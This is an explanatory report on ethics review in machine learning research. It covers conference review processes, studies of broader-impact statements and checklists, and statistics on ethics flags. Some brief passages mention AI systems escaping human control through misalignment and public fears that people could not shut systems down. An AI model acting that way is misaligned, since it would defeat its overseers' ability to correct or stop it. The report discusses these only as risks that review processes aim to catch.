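# Ethics review in machine learning research and the risks it catches

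## What is ethics review in machine learning, and what is it meant to catch?

In an ethics review of machine learning research, people outside a project examine it for harm that the work might do. Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and most of what people now call AI comes from it. Its researchers publish mainly at large yearly conferences, the best known of which are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

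A machine learning project can undergo ethics review at three points. A funder may review the proposal. An institutional review board (IRB), a committee usually at a university or hospital, must approve research on human subjects. A conference may review the finished paper. The reviewers at each point see different documents and have different powers.

### One project at three checkpoints

Suppose a university team wants to build a model that generates photorealistic faces from written descriptions. It plans to collect a few million portraits from the web, train the model on them and pay crowd workers to judge which faces look real. The team would then publish a paper and put the trained model online for anyone to run.

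When a team proposes a model that generates convincing portraits of people who do not exist, the funder's reviewers can ask who needs it and whether it will help fraudsters more than film studios. Some funders run an ethics appraisal, which checks a proposal's ethical issues before or after the grant is signed. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) requires researchers to discuss their project's risks to society with a faculty panel before they receive their grant. A team can easily act on an objection at this stage because it has built nothing yet and can still choose other data or a narrower aim. But the reviewers are judging a plan, and the team may not have decided how to release the model, or may later change its mind.

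Once the project is funded, the team goes to the institutional review board (IRB) because the study uses crowd workers as raters. The board can hold up the study until the researchers rewrite a consent form or change how they treat the raters. Its authority is narrow, however, because it reviews what happens to the people who take part. It has largely no say over what others later do with the finished model. Whether the people in the portraits count as participants is a legal question.

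About a year later, the paper reaches a conference. Technical reviewers, mostly machine learning researchers, assess its scientific merit. Any of them can attach an ethics flag, as can the area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews of a batch of papers. The flag sends the paper to ethics reviewers, whom the conference recruits to assess only the ethical issues. They might object that nobody in the portraits consented, that the model draws some ethnic groups badly, or that the paper doesn't discuss impersonation.

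NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) say that authors should replace a harmful application if it is incidental to the method. The guidelines' extreme example is classifying birds instead of classifying people by ethnicity. If the application is inseparable from the contribution, as in reconstructing a face from a voice recording, reviewers should ask whether the scientific merit outweighs the harm. That question applies to a face generator, because generating faces is its purpose. A reviewer might also raise the EU AI Act, which, according to ICML's *Research Ethics*, bans systems that build facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping, the automatic collection of images from the web. Portraits used only to train a generator do not obviously fall under that ban, so the reviewer would have to ask what else the team plans to do with them.

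The heaviest penalty the conference would normally impose is rejection, and by then the model has already been built. NeurIPS (2026) accepts papers that authors have already posted online as preprints. ICLR publishes all submissions, including rejected ones, on its reviewing site after the decisions. Rejection therefore denies the authors a prestigious publication but does not take anything out of circulation.

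Reviewers may also raise no objection. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that face generation regularly came up in ethics review, but that the organisers also found papers on it that no reviewer had flagged, and found them only through a late keyword search.

### From a blog post to a code of ethics

Ethics review at machine learning conferences is recent. In 2018 a group of computer scientists published a proposal, *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), on the blog of the Future of Computing Academy, part of the ACM, a professional society for computing. They complained that others in their field advertised the benefits of their work and left out the harms, and compared this to doctors writing about a treatment and ignoring its side effects.

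They proposed changing peer review so that reviewers of papers and grant proposals would insist that authors discuss all reasonable impacts, bad as well as good, and support the discussion with evidence. As a first, lenient standard of "reasonable", they suggested that authors should address any harm relevant to their paper that the media had reported widely. Authors whose work looked harmful on balance should name the technology or policy that might offset the harm.

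Hecht and colleagues argued that grant reviewers should be very critical of work whose impact was still judged negative, because no researcher is entitled to public money for work against the public interest. They thought conferences should publish such work anyway, but that the research community should count a habit of choosing anti-social projects against a researcher in decisions about jobs and promotion, as it does plagiarism.

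They expected authors to protest that nobody can predict how others will use a technology. They replied that authors already make such predictions whenever they promise benefits. This is a better answer to the complaint that the requirement is unfair than to the complaint that the predictions will be inaccurate, since guessing at benefits does not make anyone good at guessing harms. They also expected some boilerplate, but thought even that would be better than saying nothing.

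In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a broader-impact statement, a passage on the possible good and bad consequences of the research for society. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) wrote in *AI Ethics Statements* that the conference "broke new ground" with this requirement. The requirement was light. Researchers with very theoretical work could write that the section did not apply, and no paper could be rejected solely on the basis of its statement, according to the conference's answers to authors' questions, quoted in *More than 10k scientific papers were retracted in 2023*, a page on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. NeurIPS also piloted an ethics review that year under Iason Gabriel.

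In 2021, after one year, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist with questions on negative societal impacts, reproducibility and other matters. It also expanded the ethics review, recruiting 105 ethics reviewers and assigning them to every flagged paper, including those with poor technical prospects, which the pilot had left out. Bengio and colleagues describe the aim as "educational, not prohibitive", and on that view researchers with weak papers need the advice as much as anyone.

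ICLR had a code of ethics by August 2020. The NeurIPS Code of Ethics followed in April 2023, according to NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024). Hecht and colleagues' 2018 proposal would have allowed even harmful papers to be published, but under its current code, NeurIPS refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal.

### The rules in 2026

Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS and ICML advise the people who decide which papers to accept. NeurIPS (2026) states in its call for ethics reviewers that only the main program committee accepts or rejects papers. At ICML, the decision belongs to the program chairs, the researchers who run the selection. ICLR reserves the right to reject work that violates its code, but its guides for authors and senior area chairs don't describe a comparable process involving ethics reviewers.

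| | NeurIPS | ICML | ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors must | Follow the Code of Ethics and complete a checklist that covers societal impact | Discuss risks directly associated with the method, application or data | Acknowledge the Code of Ethics; an ethics statement is optional |
| Who raises a concern | Reviewers and area chairs | Reviewers; the area chair sorts the flags | Reviewers; authors can write to their area chair |
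| Who examines it | An ethics review committee | Two ethics reviewers, and an ethics chair if they see no remedy | Program chairs take questions about ethics |
| Who can reject on ethical grounds | Program chairs, in extreme cases | Program chairs, with advice from the area chair and ethics chair | The conference, at any point |

A count of ethics reviews at NeurIPS misses some of the clearest cases, because a reviewer who sees a plain violation does not need an ethics review and should take it to the area chair. The handbook's examples are a paper on deadlier autonomous weapons and a paper that fails to discuss the dual-use implications of its method (dual use means that the same result can serve beneficial and harmful ends). Technical reviewers also weigh ethics in their own scores, since the two highest marks on the form require that no ethical consideration remain unaddressed.

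ICML gives its area chairs wide discretion to dismiss an ethics flag, resolve it with the authors, or pass the paper on to ethics reviewers. Its instructions give an example of a flag to dismiss, in which a reviewer worries that a purely theoretical advance could serve some unethical use when it could equally serve many other uses. This rule keeps ethics reviewers from having to assess too many remote possibilities, but it also excludes much general-purpose research from their review.

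Conferences also use the word "ethics" for research integrity, where misconduct corrupts the scientific record rather than injuring people. When ICLR (2026) looked back on a round with 19,525 submissions, the code violations it described concerned the use of AI in writing: undisclosed use, reviews written by language models, and references to nonexistent publications. For the next conference, whose papers were due in September 2026, ICLR requires a statement on the use of AI but still only recommends one on ethics. ICML sends plagiarism and fraud to the program chairs instead of the ethics reviewers.

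### Three kinds of risk

The NeurIPS code of ethics distinguishes harm caused by the research process from harm caused by what the research leads to. The risk of the first kind is called conduct risk. It arises, for example, when a team pays its crowd workers less than the local minimum wage, which the code forbids. A reviewer can usually check for conduct risk by asking for the pay rate, the consent form or the IRB's approval.

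Downstream risk is the risk of harm from the later use, misuse or spread of what the research produced. For example, a scammer might fill a dating site with generated faces. No document can settle in advance how likely such harm is, so reviewers have to forecast it. The 2023 guidelines give two reasons this is hard. Most papers offer general methods at some distance from any application, and real-world effects often build up over many papers, which makes them hard to trace to any one paper.

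Hazardous research is work whose downstream risks include large-scale or irreversible harm. The 2023 guidelines mention machine learning methods for drug discovery, which researchers have shown can also help design biochemical weapons. Hazardous research also includes work that could lead to AI systems escaping human control, perhaps through misalignment, where a system pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. On the 2026 NeurIPS review form, a reviewer with either concern would probably tick "safety and security", which is also the natural box for an ordinary software vulnerability.

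People disagree about which of these risks matter most. Some prioritize harms that already fall on identifiable people, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitative pay, and distrust forecasts of catastrophe. Others prioritize harm that would affect millions or be irreversible, even if it is improbable. Some researchers worry more that review will hinder science, and the 2023 guidelines accommodate this concern by stating that ethics should guide discovery and not limit it. The NeurIPS code lists its areas of concern without ranking them. ICLR comes closer to a ranking by asking researchers to put the needs of less advantaged groups first when interests conflict.

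### What catching a risk requires

A review process catches a risk only if someone raises it, someone competent confirms it, the research or its release changes in response, and the change lasts.

Whoever happens to read the proposal or paper has to flag the risk. At a conference, that is usually a technical reviewer, whose main task is to judge whether the method works. Reviewers of this kind did not flag some face-generation papers in 2021.

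An ethics reviewer checks whether a flagged concern is justified. Under the 2024 NeurIPS guidelines, the reviewer's task is to "validate or disprove" the flag, and some flags are expected to prove unfounded. Whether a reviewer is competent to do this depends on the subject. An expert on consent can judge the portraits in the imagined project without knowing how much a new generator adds to what swindlers already have.

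Once reviewers identify a problem, something has to change. In many of the 2021 cases, Bengio and colleagues write, ethics reviewers only asked the authors to reflect on an issue and discuss it in the paper. In others they asked for further experiments, a different dataset, limits on distribution or similar changes. A new paragraph about impersonation may inform readers, but it doesn't make the face generator less useful to a swindler. Using different portraits or requiring users to accept conditions before accessing the model would change the research or its release.

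A conference is least able to check whether a change lasts. The team could restrict access to its model when it submits the final version of the paper, then post the model openly six months later. NeurIPS reserves the right to investigate after publication and can revoke a paper's published status, but that would not remove copies of the model that people had already downloaded.

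## What do authors write when asked about the harms of their work?

Authors are often the first people who could raise a risk, because they know what a method does and where it fails before any reviewer sees it. In 2020, NeurIPS required a broader-impact statement with every paper, which produced a large sample of what machine learning researchers write when given the chance to raise risks.

### Length and effort

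Ashurst and colleagues extracted the statements from all 1,898 papers that the conference accepted that year. They assumed that anyone who wrote more than 60 words had made an attempt, and they read the 361 shorter statements to find those whose authors had in effect declined. They counted 185 such papers, or 10%. These included 45 of the 74 statements they found ambiguous, for example because the authors called the section inapplicable but then mentioned a real application. Had they counted none or all of the 74, the rate would have been 7% or 11%.

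Authors refused to answer most often where the rules allowed it, at 25% in theory and 24% in optimization, compared with 2% in applications and 1% in the social aspects of machine learning. Three quarters of the theorists still wrote something, though they probably didn't have to.

Most statements were short, with a mean of 169 words and a median of 138. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It covers misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on those topics. Statements in language processing papers averaged 340 words (223 without GPT-3's), while those in computer vision papers averaged 166, although that field includes face generation and much surveillance technology.

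Where the authors worked made less difference. The opt-out rate was 11% for papers by academics alone, 9% for collaborations with industry and 7% for papers by companies alone, though the last figure is based on eight papers. Authors based only in the United States wrote 182 words on average, and those based only in China wrote 135. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that attitudes to ethics may differ between the two countries, and also that some authors find it harder than others to write in English.

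In a survey of NeurIPS authors by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault, which Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of respondents had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one.

### Which harms authors named

Ashurst and colleagues counted words to compare how much space authors gave to good and bad effects. On average, a statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and 1.3 synonyms of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". They call this a crude proxy. For example, the count misses the benefit when an author writes that a method could help doctors, because the sentence uses none of the listed words.

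Close reading gives similar results. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) did a thematic analysis of 300 of the 2020 statements, grouping what recurred into themes. The analysis covered which topics authors raised, how specific and certain they were about consequences, and what they recommended for reducing harm. Some authors left out negative effects, some denied there were any, and others mentioned them only briefly. Bias was the most common concern, in 24% of statements, followed by robustness and reliability in 21% and privacy in 19%. Interpretability, meaning whether people can understand how a model reaches its output, appeared in 10%.

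Authors in language processing wrote about much the same things. For *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,580 ethics statements from papers of 2022 and 2023 in the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional society. Two annotators labelled the concerns in each statement, and a third settled disagreements. More than a third of the papers identified no ethical issue. The most common type of statement was a disclaimer, in which authors said they saw no concerns, had paid their annotators fairly or had followed the society's code. The harms authors named most often were bias, misuse, privacy, misinformation, toxicity and environmental impact, and many hedged them with words such as "potential" and "possible".

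*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined papers from the 2024 conference of the International Society for Music Information Retrieval (ISMIR), which gives authors an optional extra page for ethics. Of the 133 papers, 37 included an ethics statement on that page. Six of these statements only reported IRB approval and two others also left out the effects of the work, so 29 discussed them. The study also covered 25 prominent papers on music generation from the past five years, 13 of which had some kind of ethics statement.

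| Share of statements that mention | NeurIPS 2020 (300 statements) | ISMIR 2024 (29) | Prominent music papers (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in general | 24% | 24% | 46% |
| Privacy | 19% | 10% | Not reported |
| Environment or climate | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Effects on jobs | 6% | 28% | 54% |
| Copyright | Not reported | 45% | 15% |

The copyright row suggests why it is hard to interpret a harm's absence from a statement. Copyright was the most common concern at ISMIR, but only two of the prominent papers' statements mention it. Of those 25 papers, 20 had at least one author from industry, and Barnett and colleagues suspect that companies are wary of acknowledging infringement in print. One team had scraped about 50,000 songs from Spotify and used its statement to argue that this was legal. Barnett and colleagues' suspicion is unconfirmed, because there are only thirteen statements and the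 two groups of papers also differ in subject. But people who train music models on commercial recordings have surely heard of copyright, so their statements may leave out harms they considered but were unwilling to publish.

Newspapers had covered bias, privacy and copyright at length, so many authors would meet the lenient first standard that Hecht and colleagues proposed. But authors wrote less about harms that nobody had yet reported, where their technical knowledge would have been most useful.

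### Who is supposed to prevent the harm

The 2021 statements were optional and focused on negative effects. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) searched that year's accepted papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found statements in 768 of them, or 33%. About 90% of authors had written one the year before.

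The search method may account for some of this fall. Liu and colleagues checked a dozen of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no discussion that their search had missed, but so small a sample can't rule out a fair number of misses. The conference had also changed its page limits. In 2020 the statement didn't count towards the limit, while in 2021 authors received one extra page to use for anything. Even so, most authors seem to have stopped writing about harms in any recognisable form once they no longer had to.

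Liu and colleagues then coded a random sample of 231 statements for agency, meaning whether the authors seemed to think they could do anything about a harm, and for responsibility, meaning whether they accepted that they should. Many statements attributed the harm to causes outside the authors' own work. Thirty-three (14%) attributed it to malicious users, who might make deepfakes or spy on people, and 41 (18%) to users who applied the method to the wrong task or outside its intended conditions. Another 23 attributed it to biased data or a biased model underneath the new one; the paper gives this as 14% of the sample, though 23 of 231 is 10%. One paper on video said that others could use its approach "for a variety of purposes beyond our control".

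Liu and colleagues interpret such passages as a sign that authors feel they lack agency. But an author who names a malicious user may be right about where the harm would come from, and NeurIPS had asked its authors to think about misuse. The interpretation is more convincing when authors name a culprit without proposing a remedy, as most did. Only 26 statements (11%) proposed a way to reduce the harm, and in 5 (2%) the authors had already put one into practice. Some of the proposals were empty. One team warned that its algorithm could help someone identify and discriminate against minorities, then asked only that nobody be able to use it for harmful purposes. Among the five teams that had acted, one addressed the energy use of transformers, the networks behind today's language models, by offering a faster approximation, which researchers would want for its speed anyway.

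Authors who accepted that somebody should act tended to name practitioners, their subfield or future researchers. They asked practitioners to take "care" or "caution", usually without further guidance. A paper on clustering, which sorts data into groups, shows how authors assigned responsibility to their subfield. Its authors conceded that clustering methods in general raise fairness and privacy problems but expected their own work to add no new ones. This may well be true, but it may also be true of every other clustering paper, in which case no clustering researcher would have to address the existing problems.

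Outright denial was less common, with authors writing in 18 statements (8%) that theoretical work has no societal impact. In 84 (36%) they discussed benefits, although the conference had asked about harms. They also discussed harms in nearly all of these, and claimed in only two that the benefits were greater.

### When the question comes on a form

The wording of a question strongly affects the answers. The New Interfaces for Musical Expression (NIME) conference requires an ethics statement, and Barnett and colleagues found statements in 49 of 50 AI papers from 2024 and 2025. The conference's instructions mention funding, conflicts of interest, informed consent and animal welfare, and most authors wrote a paragraph on those items. They reported on conduct risk because the conference had asked about it, and few went on to discuss downstream risk.

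The NeurIPS checklist asks authors whether their paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts. They must answer "Yes", "No" or "NA" and justify the answer in one or two sentences. According to the instructions, reprinted in *FormCoach* (2025), the conference rejects a paper unread if it lacks a checklist, but a "No" is generally not grounds for rejection.

Recent papers give the same answer for different reasons. *ModHiFi* (2025), on modifying trained models, answers "No" because the research is foundational and not tied to any particular application. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), on statistical tests, answers "No" because it describes only a benefit, which is that its method curbs p-hacking, the practice of reworking an analysis until it yields a significant result. *Mechanistic Critics for Sample-Efficient NPU Design-Space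 Exploration* (2026), on designing AI chips, also answers "No", but lists alongside that answer harms that the paper itself could have discussed and didn't, including wider use of AI systems that need a lot of computing power. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) answers "Yes" on the grounds that it contains an impact statement and that the work, being mostly theoretical, raises no societal or ethical concern. Anyone who counted only the answers would credit the diffusion paper with a discussion of harms and the chip paper with none.

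EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, released the checklists of its accepted papers for 2025. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) used a language model to extract 73,922 answers from 3,214 of these checklists. They checked a sample of 71 by hand against the originals and found three errors in 2,911 items. All authors had to answer whether they had discussed any potential risks of their work, and Jinnath and Zhao report that 53% dismissed the question. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for NeurIPS.

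"Dismissed" may be too strong a word for the 53%. They analyse only 223 "No" answers, about 12% of the 1,809 papers in the main track, so most of the 53% presumably marked the question as not applicable. An author who answers "No" also admits only that the paper doesn't discuss risks, not that there are none. On the other hand, "Yes" can overstate what a paper contains. Some authors supported it by pointing to their limitations section, which discussed only technical shortcomings.

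Authors seem to have put more effort into explaining some answers than others. On the question about risks, 17% of those who answered "No" left the explanation blank, compared with 3% on a question about their use of AI assistants. Across all questions, 45% of the explanations for a "No" were blank or no more than ten words long. Jinnath and Zhao concede that length is a rough test, since ten words can be enough. Careless answers were also common. In 15.5% of the main-track checklists (the paper's abstract says 6%), authors answered "No" to a general question, such as whether they had used or created any datasets or models, and then "Yes" to a question that only made sense if the first answer was "Yes".

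Authors have some reason to tick "Yes". Jinnath and Zhao cite a study by Ian Magnusson and colleagues of 10,405 submissions that used an earlier checklist on reproducibility. Papers with more "Yes" answers had a higher acceptance rate. This may simply be because better papers meet more of the checklist's criteria, but an anxious author could conclude that ticking "Yes" improves the chance of acceptance.

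No comparable analysis of ICML's impact statements seems to exist. The conference's 2026 guidance tells authors who use datasets with copyrighted material to "acknowledge and address this in the impact statement". If authors comply, their statements will show whether the reticence in the prominent music papers persists when authors are asked directly.

### Misuse, catastrophe and loss of control

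In the 2021 sample, 33 statements mention malicious users, which is the clearest count of misuse. Ashurst and colleagues counted 113 uses of "malicious" in 1,898 statements from 2020, so at most 6% of those statements used the word, though others could have described misuse in different words. They also counted 202 uses of "safety", but a word count doesn't show whether the concern was a delivery robot crashing or an AI system resisting its operators.

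None of these studies reports how many authors mentioned catastrophic harm or loss of human control, but Liu and colleagues cite individual cases. In one statement, the authors said their work could aid the development of biochemical weapons. In another, they worried about misalignment and suggested fine-tuning agents on human preferences before deployment. Liu and colleagues observe that authors repeatedly named the same few malicious uses, which differ widely in severity. They also argue that mentioning chemical weapons without explaining why the benefits justify the risk gives readers reason to doubt the value of the work.

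The public raises loss of control and unemployment more readily than authors do. Karamolegkou and colleagues asked 200 people, most of them between 20 and 40 years old, what worried them about language technology. Some wondered whether people might become unable to shut the systems down, or whether the systems might "become hostile towards humanity". These fears hardly appeared in the papers. About a quarter of the respondents who did not work in the field mentioned unemployment, while authors mentioned it in only 10 of the 1,580 statements. Part of the gap is to be expected, because the survey covered a whole technology and each statement covers one paper.

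How much it matters that the statements leave out catastrophe depends on what one expects from a single paper. People who put present harms first can point out that most of these papers contribute almost nothing to any disaster, so mentioning one would be filler. Those who fear loss of control would answer that it is likely to come from general methods that make all systems more capable. In 2020, NeurIPS exempted much of that research by letting authors decline to discuss impacts if their work was too general to have a foreseeable application. The statements in these studies date mostly from 2020 to 2024, so we cannot infer from them what authors would write about the more capable systems of 2026.

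### Hopes and fears compared with the findings

*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) lists four possible benefits and six possible problems of the NeurIPS requirement, drawn largely from experience with IRBs and with funders that ask applicants about impact.

| Expectation | What the studies found |
|---|---|
| Hope: authors foresee uses and risks early | Authors mostly named familiar harms. None of the studies compares their forecasts with later events. |
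| Hope: researchers, companies and policymakers act on the statements | In 5 of 231 statements from 2021 the authors had reduced a harm themselves. None of the studies follows companies or policymakers. |
| Hope: researchers reflect on their work | About 90% wrote a statement in 2020, most of them probably in under two hours. |
| Hope: the field sees where it agrees and works with outsiders | Privacy, bias and robustness recur. In the authors' survey, 16% had sought outside support. |
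| Fear: poor statements | Many were short, one-sided or confined to technical effects. |
| Fear: ethics looks trivial | Very short statements fit this fear, but some narrow papers have little to report. |
| Fear: researchers resent the task | Some complained on social media. The statements cannot show how many agreed. |
| Fear: readers feel falsely reassured | None of the studies asked readers. |
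| Fear: ethics looks like an add-on, or like a job for individual researchers | Blank and contradictory checklist answers suggest an add-on. Authors often passed responsibility to others. |
| Fear: the field splits into camps | The statements offer no evidence either way. |

Prunkl and colleagues worried that the requirement would present individual researchers as the best judges of their own work, when preventing harm takes many people. Almost the opposite happened in 2021, when authors often agreed that prevention takes many people and some used this as a reason to leave the matter to others.

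Catching a risk depends most on researchers thinking about it and acting on it. A statement about harms is weak evidence that they did either. Researchers who argued about a risk for months might write the same paragraph as researchers who started on the evening of the deadline. A team that dropped a dangerous experiment may never mention it in its paper, and a thoughtful page on misuse can accompany a model that anyone may download. To find out whether requiring statements changed any research, someone would have to compare projects before and after their authors faced the question, or interview the authors. Liu and colleagues recommend that researchers consider societal impact from the start of a project.

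Asking researchers about risks early may still not be enough. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British research funder that asked nanoscientists applying for money to list the environmental, health and societal risks of their projects. Very few applicants mentioned environmental effects, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they said they had lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". The applicants who went further had brought specialists from other disciplines into their projects.

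## Which papers do reviewers flag, and how reliably?

Technical reviewers can tick a box on the review form to flag a harm, even if the authors left it out of their paper. Ethics reviewers usually see a paper only if somebody has ticked that box.

### From the checkbox to an ethics reviewer

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reprints the form that NeurIPS used in 2021. Every reviewer had to say whether the paper needed an ethics review. Those who said yes could describe the problem and choose the expertise an ethics reviewer would need, from seven areas or "I don't know", but both fields were optional.

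An algorithm then searched for two ethics reviewers with the right expertise for each flagged paper. It was designed to avoid overloading anyone, and each ethics reviewer had four or five papers on average. According to Bengio and colleagues, 202 papers received two ethics reviews, 48 received one and 14 received none. The ethics reviewers didn't have to read the papers in full, but without a full read they found it hard to judge whether the authors had thought about an issue.

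Conferences recruit ethics reviewers before knowing which issues will be flagged, so their expertise can be a poor match for those issues. In 2021, 92 of the 105 ethics reviewers had expertise in bias and fairness, which technical reviewers flagged in 34 papers. Only 13 had expertise in legal compliance, which was flagged in 28 papers.

Ethics reviewers also work quickly. Chen and Lakkaraju, who chaired the NeurIPS ethics review in 2024, scheduled it for the ten days from 16 to 26 July, starting four days after the main reviews closed. In 2026, NeurIPS asked each ethics reviewer for up to five reviews between 6 and 20 July, which overlapped with ICML, and kept an emergency period open until 13 August for late requests.

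Other conferences screen flagged papers before sending them to ethics reviewers. At ICLR 2023, the five program chairs went through 190 flagged papers. They didn't pass on plagiarism cases, or papers on potentially biased models if nobody had deployed the model and they saw no immediate harm. The ethics committee discussed at least 20 papers in detail. ICLR gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10, and reviewed the ethics of a lower-scoring paper only if it might still be accepted.

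ACL, the language processing society, also screens flagged papers before giving them a full ethics review. At its 2024 conference, the ethics chairs judged that 75 of 391 flagged papers needed one (*2024Q3 Reports*, 2024).

ICML must filter flagged papers even more strictly, or its reviewers must flag far fewer. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML 2026 had 24,661 submissions, 17,886 reviewers and 56 ethics reviewers. If each ethics reviewer had taken five papers, and every paper had two ethics reviewers, they could have covered 140 papers, or 0.6% of submissions. ICML doesn't seem to publish how many papers its reviewers flag.

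### How many papers reviewers flag

ICLR publishes all its reviews, so outsiders can count the flags. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) searched 185,194 ICLR reviews for a ticked ethics box and found 2,498 flagged papers, including 107 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. At NeurIPS, rejected authors can keep their reviews private, and most do. Liu and colleagues could read the ethics reviews of only 50 papers from 2021, because the reviews of 215 rejected papers were not public. We therefore depend on what the organisers report for NeurIPS.

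| Conference | Submissions | Flagged papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 (main track) | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
| NeurIPS 2022, as counted in 2022 | 10,858 | 500 | 4.6% |
| NeurIPS 2022, as counted in 2023 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% |
| ICLR 2022 | 3,422 | 107 | 3.1% |
| ICLR 2023 | 4,955 | 190 | 3.8% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 1,100 | 5.6% |

Flags at ICLR rose tenfold in four years, but submissions rose almost sixfold, so the share of papers flagged nearly doubled. We can't tell from these counts whether the papers became more worrying or reviewers became more willing to flag them. The submission totals for 2022 and 2023 come from Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary*, a web page of conference statistics, and the 2026 total comes from ICLR.

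NeurIPS does not seem to have published any counts of ethics flags after 2023. Its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) covers the main track, which had 21,575 submissions and 20,518 reviewers. Its *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) covers a separate track for new datasets and tests, which had 1,995 submissions. Neither includes a figure for ethics flags. At the 2023 rates, reviewers would have flagged about 900 papers in 2025, but this is only an extrapolation.

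The table has two rows for NeurIPS 2022 because the organisers' figures conflict. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) lists 419 flagged papers in the main track and 81 in the datasets track. A table published a year later and marked as preliminary (NeurIPS, 2023) gives 362 and 112 for the same year. The 112 equals the 81 flagged papers plus the 31 in which ethics reviewers had confirmed an issue, so someone may have counted those 31 twice, but that would not explain why the main-track figure fell by 57.

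The discrepancy affects how large the improvement looks. The 2023 chairs reported that the flag rate in the datasets track had fallen from 25% to 11%, and believed such trends showed that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. With the earlier count of 81, the rate fell from 18% to 11%. Either way, reviewers flagged dataset papers far more often than main-track papers, whose flag rate was 3.2% in 2023. This is consistent with reviewers mostly noticing conduct risk, since a dataset paper has to explain where its data came from and a reviewer can see whether anyone consented.

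### What the flags are about

The next table gives the areas that reviewers named in the main track. A paper can appear under several areas. The 2022 figures are those published in 2023.

| Area | 2021 (265 papers) | 2022 (362) | 2023 (395) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 34 (12.8%) | 47 (13.0%) | 122 (30.9%) |
| Privacy and security | 51 (19.2%) | 63 (17.4%) | 91 (23.0%) |
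| Inadequate data and algorithm evaluation | 22 (8.3%) | 35 (9.7%) | 83 (21.0%) |
| Inappropriate applications and impact | 52 (19.6%) | 47 (13.0%) | 76 (19.2%) |
| Research integrity | 47 (17.7%) | 56 (15.5%) | 63 (15.9%) |
| Responsible research practice | 30 (11.3%) | 30 (8.3%) | 61 (15.4%) |
| Breach of the NeurIPS Code of Ethics | Not an option | Not an option | 53 (13.4%) |
| Legal compliance | 28 (10.6%) | 17 (4.7%) | 39 (9.9%) |
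| "I don't know" | Not reported | 38 (10.5%) | Not an option |
| No area named | Not reported | 80 (22.1%) | Not allowed |

The 2023 percentages here differ from the published ones because NeurIPS divided the 2023 counts by 362, the number of papers flagged the year before, instead of by 395. It reported fairness concerns in 33.7% of flagged papers, but the correct figure is 30.9% (122 of 395).

A change to the form causes a bigger problem. From 2023, main-track reviewers had to name at least one area of concern, while in 2022 they had named none for 80 papers and ticked "I don't know" for 38. The 2023 chairs wrote that reviewers had flagged fairness concerns at nearly triple the rate of 2022, but if we leave those papers out, the share rose from 19% of the remaining 244 papers in 2022 to 31% in 2023. On the same basis, the share flagged for inappropriate applications stayed at 19%, and the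 share flagged for privacy fell slightly. Reviewers also ticked more boxes per paper once they had to tick one, about 1.5 compared with 1.2 among the 244, which would push up the share for every area.

The same change makes the overall trend harder to interpret. The flag rate in the main track fell from 3.5% in 2022 to 3.2% in 2023. Without the 80 flags in 2022 that named no area, it would have risen from 2.7%.

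These area names are broad, and none refers to weapons or loss of control. The organisers described the papers in more detail. In 2021, the issues included text and voice generators that could produce misinformation, facial and voice recognition, and attacks on publicly deployed systems whose owners the authors had not properly warned before publication. Some authors had used datasets that the creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. At ACL in 2024, the main themes were how authors built their collections of text, attacks on language models, and the use of language models for purposes they may not suit, such as predictions in health or law. Some of these problems are easy to miss. For example, the licence for MIMIC, a medical dataset, forbids researchers to send the records to a company like OpenAI through its programming interface, which is how many researchers would normally run an experiment.

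### Flags with nothing behind them

Many flags are false positives. Luccioni and colleagues read 115 flagged main-track papers from 2022 by hand because the reviewers hadn't named an area, and found no apparent issue in 103 of them. Those 103 alone account for about a quarter of the year's 419 main-track flags. In the datasets track, reviewers named an area every time, but 50 of the 81 flagged papers still had no apparent issue. So requiring reviewers to name an area, as NeurIPS did from 2023, probably removes some careless flags but won't remove most of the mistaken ones.

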